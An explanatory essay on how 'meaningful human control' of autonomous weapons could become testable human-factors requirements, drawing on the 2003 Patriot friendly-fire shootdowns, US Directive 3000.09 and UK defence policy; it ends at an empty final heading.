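# Turning Meaningful Human Control of Weapons into Human-Factors Requirements

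## What human control means and why a place in the loop does not specify it

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should have real, not merely formal, control over weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. Such weapons already exist. Since the 1970s, the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships has been able to detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without a person choosing each one. Some artillery shells release munitions that search a patch of ground for the heat of a vehicle engine. Governments, campaigners and armed forces broadly agree that people must stay in control of such weapons, but they have not agreed on a legal definition of that control. The engineers who build and test the weapons need something more exact than a principle, and they could look for it in human factors, the study of what people can perceive, decide and do when they work with machines.

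### Where the demand came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013, when Article 36, a British NGO that works against harm from weapons, criticised the UK government's policy on unmanned aircraft. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it was only a small technical step for an aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 argued that a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little, because somebody sets at least some parameters for any weapon anyone has imagined. It asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack and listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target,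 the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The term soon reached Geneva, where states discuss limits on particular weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 member states agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons the following May. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that many states at that meeting welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work. It also notes that people were using the phrase without Article 36's last three words, "over individual attacks", so it could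 mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. These are different tasks for a designer, because an engineer can look for control over a weapon system in its design, whereas control over an attack also depends on where, when and against whom a commander uses the weapon.

The demand for human control usually rests on legal, ethical and operational reasons, which *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets out. The legal reason is that the law of armed conflict binds people. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and call off an attack if the facts change. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, and so needs other controls that give reasonable certainty about its effects.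 The ethical reason is that machines are not moral agents. On this view, a person must actually make the decision to kill and bear responsibility for it.

The operational reason for human control is that commanders want weapons that do what they expect. *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (Scharre, 2014) describes a 1980s American anti-ship missile that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The US Navy withdrew it in the 1990s, and officers told Scharre that nobody had ever properly understood how to use it, because crews did not know where to fire without good information on where the ships were. The evidence is anecdotal, but it fits his wider observation that later versions of such weapons tend to have a person involved in target selection again.

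These reasons do not all lead to the same requirement. Better automation might satisfy the operational reason with less human involvement, but it could never satisfy the ethical one, which calls for a human decision even where a machine would choose equally well. Boulanin and colleagues found experts divided on the law. Some expect technology to lift the present limits, while others think the law will always require human judgement in context. Both groups accepted three practical measures: limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration, limits on the environment of use, and supervision by a person who can intervene. The first two are forms of prior control, which people exercise before the weapon acts.

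### In, on and out of the loop

An older way of describing human involvement refers to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a weapon system finds, selects and attacks targets. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive has near equivalents, and Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the on-the-loop weapon to the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The organisation also counted some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited.

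A person can be in the loop without having meaningful control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. The operator is in the loop because the weapon fires only on their command. Such control is nominal, meaning that a person is formally part of the process but lacks the time, understanding or means to change the outcome.

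Suppose two operators must each approve every attack their system proposes. The first has two minutes, a clear picture of the target and its surroundings, and an abort command that works after launch. The second has five seconds and a list of coordinates. A diagram of either system would show the same box labelled "human approves" in the same place. But the first operator can notice a bus approaching the target and stop the attack, while the second can do little except agree.

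A person may also have a fair degree of control from outside the loop. Article 36 discussed sensor-fused munitions such as the German SMArt 155, which strike the first object in a search area that matches a programmed profile. The commander cannot influence what they hit after launch. But if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there. Otherwise, the area may also contain a tractor or school bus whose heat matches the profile. These cases differ in the size of the area, the length of time and the quality of the information, and saying whether a person is in the loop specifies none of these.

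### The vocabulary of people and of testing

Human-factors researchers describe the differences between the two operators in terms of situation awareness, workload and calibrated trust. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) summarises the standard three-level account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is in the environment, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. A list of coordinates supports the first level at best. Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to that person's capacity, so the same display may be manageable with one target and unmanageable with twelve. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An operator can rely on the system too much and accept bad advice, or too little and reject good advice.

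Many weapon operators work in supervisory control, monitoring a system that acts by itself and intervening when needed. Puscas explains that this is demanding because people cannot keep up constant attention while nothing happens, and because the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to have the information needed to take over when it fails. Extra time alone would therefore not solve the second operator's problem, since someone who has watched a system perform correctly for months may spend two minutes confirming whatever it suggests.

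Human control also depends on the display. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, who were making the decisions throughout, shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a fighter. Puscas attributes the error partly to a complicated display that left the controllers believing the aircraft was descending towards them, and partly to overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system. Such problems belong to human systems integration, the part of systems engineering that covers staffing, training, interface design, workload and safety.

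Systems engineers use a second set of terms to state what a system must do and to check whether it does it. The example in the table is an abort control, and its figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | A statement of what a system must do or be, in a form that someone can test or measure | A trained operator can stop an attack after launch |
| Acceptance criterion | The measured value that satisfies the requirement | The weapon breaks off within three seconds of the command in 99 of 100 trials |
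| Verification | Checking that the system meets its written requirements | Engineers run the trials and count |
| Validation | Checking that the system serves its purpose in use | Crews in realistic exercises notice wrong targets and stop the attack in time |
| Certification | A formal finding by an authority that a system, or a system with its trained operators, meets set criteria under stated conditions | The authority approves this version of the weapon, with crews trained to a set standard, for use at sea |

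The difference between verification and validation is especially important for human control. An abort function could pass verification by working in every trial, and crews could still fail to use it because nothing on the screen gave them a reason to.

### The first lists of conditions

Those who wanted meaningful human control did try to say what it consists of. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for the Geneva delegates, began from two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable, and that pressing a button without awareness is not control in any substantive sense. From these they worked towards four elements:

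- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They spread these elements over three periods, with design, acquisition and training before a conflict, command decisions during it, and accountability afterwards. During a conflict, they wanted tactical-level control over each attack, so an order from a distant headquarters would not be enough. They acknowledged that "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology, and that the intervention might even come from another system. They also conceded that the level of "sufficiency" may be hard to specify in detail, and that where to draw the line is a political choice.

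Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, took a more psychological route. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted research on supervisory control into five levels and judged each of them:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. The program lists targets and a person chooses among them. This could be acceptable, if the person demonstrably has the time and attention to deliberate.
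3. The program selects one target and a person must approve it. This is unacceptable.
4. The program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. This is unacceptable.
5. The program selects and attacks with no human involvement. This is unacceptable.

The third verdict is the surprising one, because a human who must approve every attack is in the loop. Sharkey based it on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. He cited an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators working at level three were significantly less accurate. This is good evidence that an approval step can fail, but weaker evidence for rejecting all such steps, because the harm also depends on how often the advice is wrong and what else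 the operator can see, both of which a designer can change.

Sharkey ended with five necessary conditions. The commander or operator should have full contextual and situational awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack, be able to perceive and react to changes since planning, take an active cognitive part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a means to suspend or abort the attack rapidly. These conditions closely repeat the minimum standards his committee presented in Geneva in May 2014, which had drawn criticism for some time.

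### Too strict to adopt and too vague to build

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied within weeks of the Geneva meeting that a strict reading of the committee's standards would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) developed this argument in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, pointing out that nobody who launches a projectile over a hill has full awareness of where it will land, and that for most of history nobody could recall one after launch. They added that at least 30 countries operate defensive systems against missiles and rockets that may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on, and watching them so that they can switch them off. The systems had been in service for decades without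 much controversy.

In 2016, engineers who study how people and automation divide work repeated the complaint that the proposals would outlaw weapons already in accepted use, and added that the proposals were too vague to build to. Article 36 wanted "adequate" contextual information and the robotics committee wanted "full" awareness, but nobody could tell from the wording how far the two groups disagreed. Phrases such as "sufficient time for deliberation" left each manufacturer or government to decide what was sufficient. Two honest designers would decide differently, and a dishonest one could meet the letter of the rule with a token operator who then took the blame. There was also no systematic way to certify a weapon against such wording.

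Both complaints, that the rule is too strict and that it is too vague, arise because it does not specify how much time is sufficient. If "sufficient time" means time for unhurried reflection, the rule excludes the defensive systems. If it means whatever time the engagement allows, the five-second operator meets the requirement.

The engineers proposed instead to treat control as function allocation, which means deliberately deciding which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. Analysts could then measure results such as the operator's workload, or how often someone is responsible for an outcome without authority over the action that causes it. The method is testable, but it measures how well the person and machine perform as a team and does not by itself require a human to make any particular decision. People who hold the ethical view would have to add that requirement separately.

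Horowitz and Scharre's own definition has the same difficulty. It requires informed, conscious decisions, sufficient information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a weapon whose design, testing and operator training ensure effective control. The definition accommodates existing weapons and covers testing and training, but it does not specify how much information is sufficient. That may be tolerable in a treaty, and UNIDIR observed that the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Designers and testers need more detail. Whether a proposal is a set of conditions from philosophers, NATO's six dimensions of control or a rule borrowed from aviation, they need to know how the requirement would be worded and how anyone would check that it had been met.

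## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the requirements they imply

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that uses radar and computers to detect, classify and intercept missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Soldiers were supervising the system both times and had ways to stop it. Investigators later established much of what those soldiers saw, knew and had practised. The investigators' findings show which conditions for control were missing, and each can be written as a requirement.

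*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes: semi-automatic, with the operator in the loop, and automatic, with the operator on the loop and able to stop an attack. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in much more cluttered airspace, where one object is more easily mistaken for another.

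### The Tornado engagement

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, and began its descent while a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer compares each object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for hostile missiles. The descent matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. These criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

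The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. Patriot sent the object an encrypted identification query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had little idea of what else was flying nearby.

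The British board says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. Neither account specifies when its interval begins, so the longer figure may include time before the system classified the aircraft as a missile. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, like the British board, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

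The crew could have waited, and the board judged that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could also have tried to check with headquarters through the other battery, and Hawley notes that operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. But they would have needed a reason to doubt the symbol, and waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol was correct. The crew were in the loop because they decided to launch, but they had little basis for deciding otherwise.

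### The F/A-18 engagement

Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a second look at each target. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement in early April. Hawley explains that radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

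The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

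### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units did not share a reliable picture of the airspace. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than it suited this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, probably all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

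With so many friendly flights, even a rare error can produce many false alarms. Suppose that Patriot recognised every missile and mistook only one sortie in a thousand for a missile. Crews would see nine real missiles and 41 false alarms, so about four alerts in five would be false. This error rate is invented, but it shows how a system can classify almost every aircraft correctly even though most of its alerts are false. Calibrated trust depends on how often the alerts are false, and the Army had taught its crews to trust every alert. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units destroyed friendly aircraft.

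Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. The Army had become more confident in the system after its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, and it put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and trained them through routine drills. An Army board of inquiry later called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper, so he had an interest in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control and different training.

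### From findings to requirements

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, drew six system requirements from the Tornado case. One calls for alternative ways to identify aircraft when the main ones fail. Another calls for "enough control" to terminate an engagement, which is hard to test because, like "sufficient time", it doesn't specify anything to measure. The requirements in the table add measurable criteria. "Derived" marks a requirement or test that no source states, and all pass marks are illustrative.

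| Finding | Missing condition | Testable requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tornado crew had a minute at most, and waiting would probably have corrected the error | Time to check a classification | In 95 of 100 simulated alerts, a trained crew completes all identification checks before the last moment at which firing would still protect the battery | Derived |
| The Tornado's transponder gave no reply, and the battery lacked the second set of codes | Independent identification data | With an aircraft's transponder off, the crew can still identify it as friendly in 95 of 100 trials | McCarthy for the alternative method; test derived |
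| The crew saw a missile symbol based on very broad criteria | A display of classification confidence | The display shows how well the object fits the criteria, and of the alerts it marks as 80% certain, about 80% prove real in realistic trials | Derived |
| Crews had practised drills and generic threats, but not false alarms | Training and assessment in doubting the system | Before deployment, each crew rejects nine of ten false alerts and engages nine of ten real missiles in unfamiliar scenarios | Defense Science Board for confusing scenarios in training; test derived |
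| An order to ready the launchers caused one to fire | A default firing mode that separates preparing from firing | In every combination of modes, readying a launcher never fires it without a separate command | Derived; the Defense Science Board asked for more operator control in general |
| The Tornado battery reached headquarters only through another unit | Communication with other units | If a battery loses its direct link, it alerts the crew within five seconds and blocks firing at targets that only its own radar has identified, unless the crew overrides the block | Derived; McCarthy requires coordination between air and ground forces |

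Independent data has to come from a source other than the aircraft's transponder, such as another radar that has followed the aircraft since it left Iraq. If a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, loading the second set of codes would not have helped, because the same device would have had to send both replies. The confidence display needs trials with a realistic mix of traffic. If half the objects on a test range are missiles, a confidence figure calculated there will be far too high for airspace with thousands of friendly flights per missile. The crew assessment has to count missed threats as well as false alerts the crew accepts, because a crew could reject every false alert by never firing.

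### What changed and what remained unsolved

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain permission, so Hawley thought the decision took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky no more came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

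The Army then tested new Patriot software and a larger coordination centre that would give commanders a better picture of the airspace. Hawley's team watched the crews prepare in 2005 and 2006. Trainers completed the scheduled events, but the crews did not reach the performance objectives. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent in the test, and testers often rewrote events to work around what the crews could not do. Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. The evaluators could insist on a plan to fix faulty equipment but had no authority to do the same for faulty training. Someone must therefore have the power to delay fielding when crews fail a performance requirement.

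Ten years later, Hawley judged that much of this remained unsolved. Training was not substantially longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems, much as the US directive of 2012 does for autonomous weapons. But nobody had clearly defined the term, and Hawley wrote that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

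He also doubted that any amount of training would make people reliable supervisors of a complex automated system. If he is right, some crews will never pass the assessment in the table, however well the Army trains them. The assessment would still be useful, because repeated failure would be evidence against using the system in that mode.

### Whether the requirements would catch the next accident

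Requirements based only on the Tornado shootdown would have done little to protect the F/A-18. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and narrower missile criteria or a direct link to headquarters might have. But in the F/A-18 shootdown, the false track had no transponder to query, the system classified it as a different type of missile, and headquarters gave the fatal order. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had introduced a rule that launchers be kept on standby, which created the step that went wrong in the second accident. The table includes a requirement for that step only because the second accident exposed it.

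The table does not cover some other accidents. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. No rule about when Patriot may fire would have prevented that. *Meaning-less Human Control* considers the Patriot cases alongside the 1988, 2014 and 2020 shootdowns of airliners, which do not carry encrypted military transponders.

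Requirements drawn only from friendly-fire accidents also tend to favour holding fire, which has its own risks. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* attributes this to a software timing error that grew the longer the system ran. Hawley himself accepts that near-autonomous operation is necessary against a large missile attack.

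*Machine Failing* argues that concentrating on operators comes too late, because even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to correct Patriot's identification errors. It recommends instead involving operators while engineers can still change the design. It cites research on military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. This is a good reason to try the requirements in the table on early prototypes. But not every failure can be foreseen, and the study acknowledges that the ghost tracks would have been difficult to discover during development.

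The Defense Science Board's answer, which Hawley quotes, was to train crews on complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Testers could do the same, combining false tracks, lost links and confusing modes in ways that neither the crew nor the designers had seen. Hawley's experience gives this approach some support. He says human-factors specialists are good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make with automation, but poor at predicting when or how often. Passing such a test would show that a crew could handle new combinations of known problems, but not how it would handle a kind of failure the testers had not thought of.

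## American and British rules for weapon programmes

The rules that Hawley criticised required "positive human control" without defining it. Weapon programmes in the United States and Britain now follow longer rules, with clauses on displays, training, testing and approval. Few of these clauses contain a number, so the programmes must do much of the work of writing testable requirements, and they largely decide how demanding those requirements are.

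### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its central rule has barely changed since. Both the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require designs that let the people in command and at the controls apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The rule covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve every target.

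The clause closest to human factors concerns the interface, which must:

- be "readily understandable to trained operators";
- provide "transparent feedback on system status";
- provide "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating functions.

As an example of the first item, the 2023 edition added that the interface could clearly indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown needed this information.

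Another clause, on prior control, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. This is easier to test than the interface clause because the commander's plan sets numerical limits. If the plan allows 20 minutes in a five-kilometre square, testers can count how often the weapon leaves the square or is still attacking after 20 minutes.

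The directive also requires realistic testing against adaptive opponents, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Testing aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon that never fires would not pass. After the first operational tests, each new or revised operating state needs further testing, and a change in how the system moves between states may require repeating the operational test of the whole system. The F/A-18 was shot down during such a transition, as the system moved from standby to ready. That arrangement came from a commander's order rather than new software, so this clause might not have covered it. A broad reading of the separate duty to monitor changes in the operational environment could have.

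The military departments must certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise appropriate judgement. The directive sets no score that operators must reach. An official could truthfully have certified that the Patriot crews of 2005 and 2006 had completed their training, even though the crews missed their performance objectives.

### Who approves a weapon and which weapons are exempt

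Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design includes what people need to exercise judgement. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials must verify that interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgement. This second check is close to validation because it calls for evidence from people using the system as well as from its design. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need.

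Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from approval by the three officials. So are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and an operator supervises them. A Patriot battery in automatic mode that is defending a base against missiles appears to qualify. Exempt weapons still need ordinary acquisition approval and must meet the clauses on interfaces, training and testing.

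A lot therefore depends on how a programme classifies its weapon. The department must document each decision that a weapon is exempt, but the categories are not sharply defined. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in 2026, gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks, which have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm is allowed to hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking a group that an operator selected. If it is, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

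According to the same article, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive partly deals with such cases, because its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not apply to a weapon with any mode that is meant to be autonomous. But "meant to" refers to the intentions of the developer and the user, which testers cannot measure.

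### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the 2023 directive and required annual reviews after that. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *Defining Autonomy* that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Horowitz, whose 2015 definition of meaningful human control appeared earlier, had since helped write the Biden administration's policies on military AI. He told Breaking Defense that he saw far more continuity than change in the memorandum and that the Pentagon had already announced the update. The outlet added that the safeguards would depend heavily on the details of the new directive. Anyone writing requirements from the clauses above should first check whether a later edition has replaced them.

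American targeting doctrine has changed faster. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Initiating actions and monitoring actions initiated by AI are very different jobs for an operator, and a programme could defend either as an "appropriate" level of judgement.

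### From a clause to a test

The interface clause cites no design standard, but American human-factors engineers generally rely on two. MIL-STD-46855 sets out a process for analysing what people must do, supporting the design, and then testing it with users. MIL-STD-1472 contains design criteria for controls, displays, alarms and workspaces, many of them numerical. Both bind a contractor only if the contract cites them, and a programme can tailor them to its needs.

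The demand for feedback on system status shows how the two fit together. Steps four to six below are illustrative, including the pass marks.

1. **Clause.** The interface must provide "transparent feedback on system status".
2. **Task analysis.** Following MIL-STD-46855, analysts study a critical task, here switching an air defence battery from automatic to semi-automatic fire. They record what the operator needs to know, how much time there is and what feedback shows that the switch has worked. They conclude that nobody should give an order about launchers without knowing the firing mode.
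3. **Design criterion.** The 1999 edition of MIL-STD-1472 allows at most two seconds between selecting a command and seeing the computer's response.
4. **System requirement.** Every console that can ready a launcher shows the firing mode at all times and shows any change within two seconds.
5. **Verification.** Engineers change the mode 1,000 times with the computer under full load and measure the delay at each console.
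6. **Validation.** Typical crews fight a simulated raid in which the mode changes unexpectedly. They name the current mode correctly at 95 of 100 pauses, and no crew fires by readying a launcher.

Only the two-second limit comes from a standard, and it applies to computer displays in general. A system could pass step five and fail step six, because a crew can have the word "automatic" in front of them for hours without taking it into account. MIL-STD-46855 calls for trials with representative users and a comparison between the performance the task requires and the performance testers observe. But the programme decides what the task requires, so a different programme could accept 80 correct answers out of 100 and still follow the same standards.

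The directive does cite a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which ranks software partly by how much control it has over hazardous equipment and whether anything can detect a problem and intervene before an accident. Software that leaves no opportunity to intervene needs the most thorough analysis and testing. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to ask how much time an operator would have to intervene, but the standard does not specify a minimum either.

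### Test guidance and the people who apply it

The Pentagon has written more specific guidance on testing these systems. Defense Department Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, typical military users work with a system in realistic conditions. A guidebook from February 2025 covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, which happens earlier, while engineers can still change the design. Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, along with minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. For AI, the under secretary shares the work on testable requirements with the department's chief digital and AI officer. Directive 3000.09 evidently leaves others to set the values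 that testers need, because its own wording is not specific enough to test against.

Some of the offices that would supply or check those values are short of staff. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was rigorous. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services can continue testing because they keep their own test organisations. The cut mainly weakens the independent check on those tests, which is especially important where a service has chosen its own pass mark.

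*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found gaps in the Pentagon's test policies and made 13 recommendations. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles cover much more than human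 control. But the survey does show that a principle can exist for five years without being reflected in a project's requirements.

The Pentagon's present leaders want faster approvals and more evidence from use. Under Project Agincourt, an initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, the department will decide which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. Its leaders wrote in October 2026 that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises with real units could test human control better than a laboratory trial, but only if somebody records the attacks on wrong targets that crews stopped or failed to stop, as well as the right targets they hit.

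Hegseth went further in a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that he signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must also accept test results from other parts of the government and grant interim approvals where the risk looks low or manageable. The department said the memorandum did not change the rules for using these weapons in operations. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November, so the current terms may differ from those described here.

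Reusing results makes sense for hardware, since a stop command that works in Texas will probably work in Poland. Results about crews are harder to transfer, because a unit with less training or busier airspace may miss mistakes that the tested crew noticed. The memorandum recognises part of this problem by counting a delivery as a success only if operators have the training, staff and permissions to use the system lawfully and safely. Many counter-drone weapons would fall under the directive's exemption for local defence, so these quicker reviews may be the main ones they get.

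### Context-appropriate human involvement

The British counterpart to "appropriate levels of human judgment" is "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires it for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. A commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes might satisfy the policy without supervising the weapon in real time. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

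Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, turned the ministry's AI principles into internal rules in November 2024. The first part of every JSP is mandatory within the ministry and the armed forces. JSP 936 covers all military AI, from maintenance software to weapons. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Projects must assess their ethical risks and refer the most serious ones upwards. Like the American directive, JSP 936 makes people responsible for deciding what is acceptable but sets no numerical threshold.

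The British human-factors standard, Def Stan 00-251, has requirements for the process a contractor follows and for the finished system. The project team selects the ones that apply and writes them into the contract. The two kinds of requirement correspond roughly to MIL-STD-46855 and MIL-STD-1472, and they leave a similar gap. The contractor can show that it studied the operators' workload, but the project team has to decide how much workload is too much.

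### An assurance argument for human control

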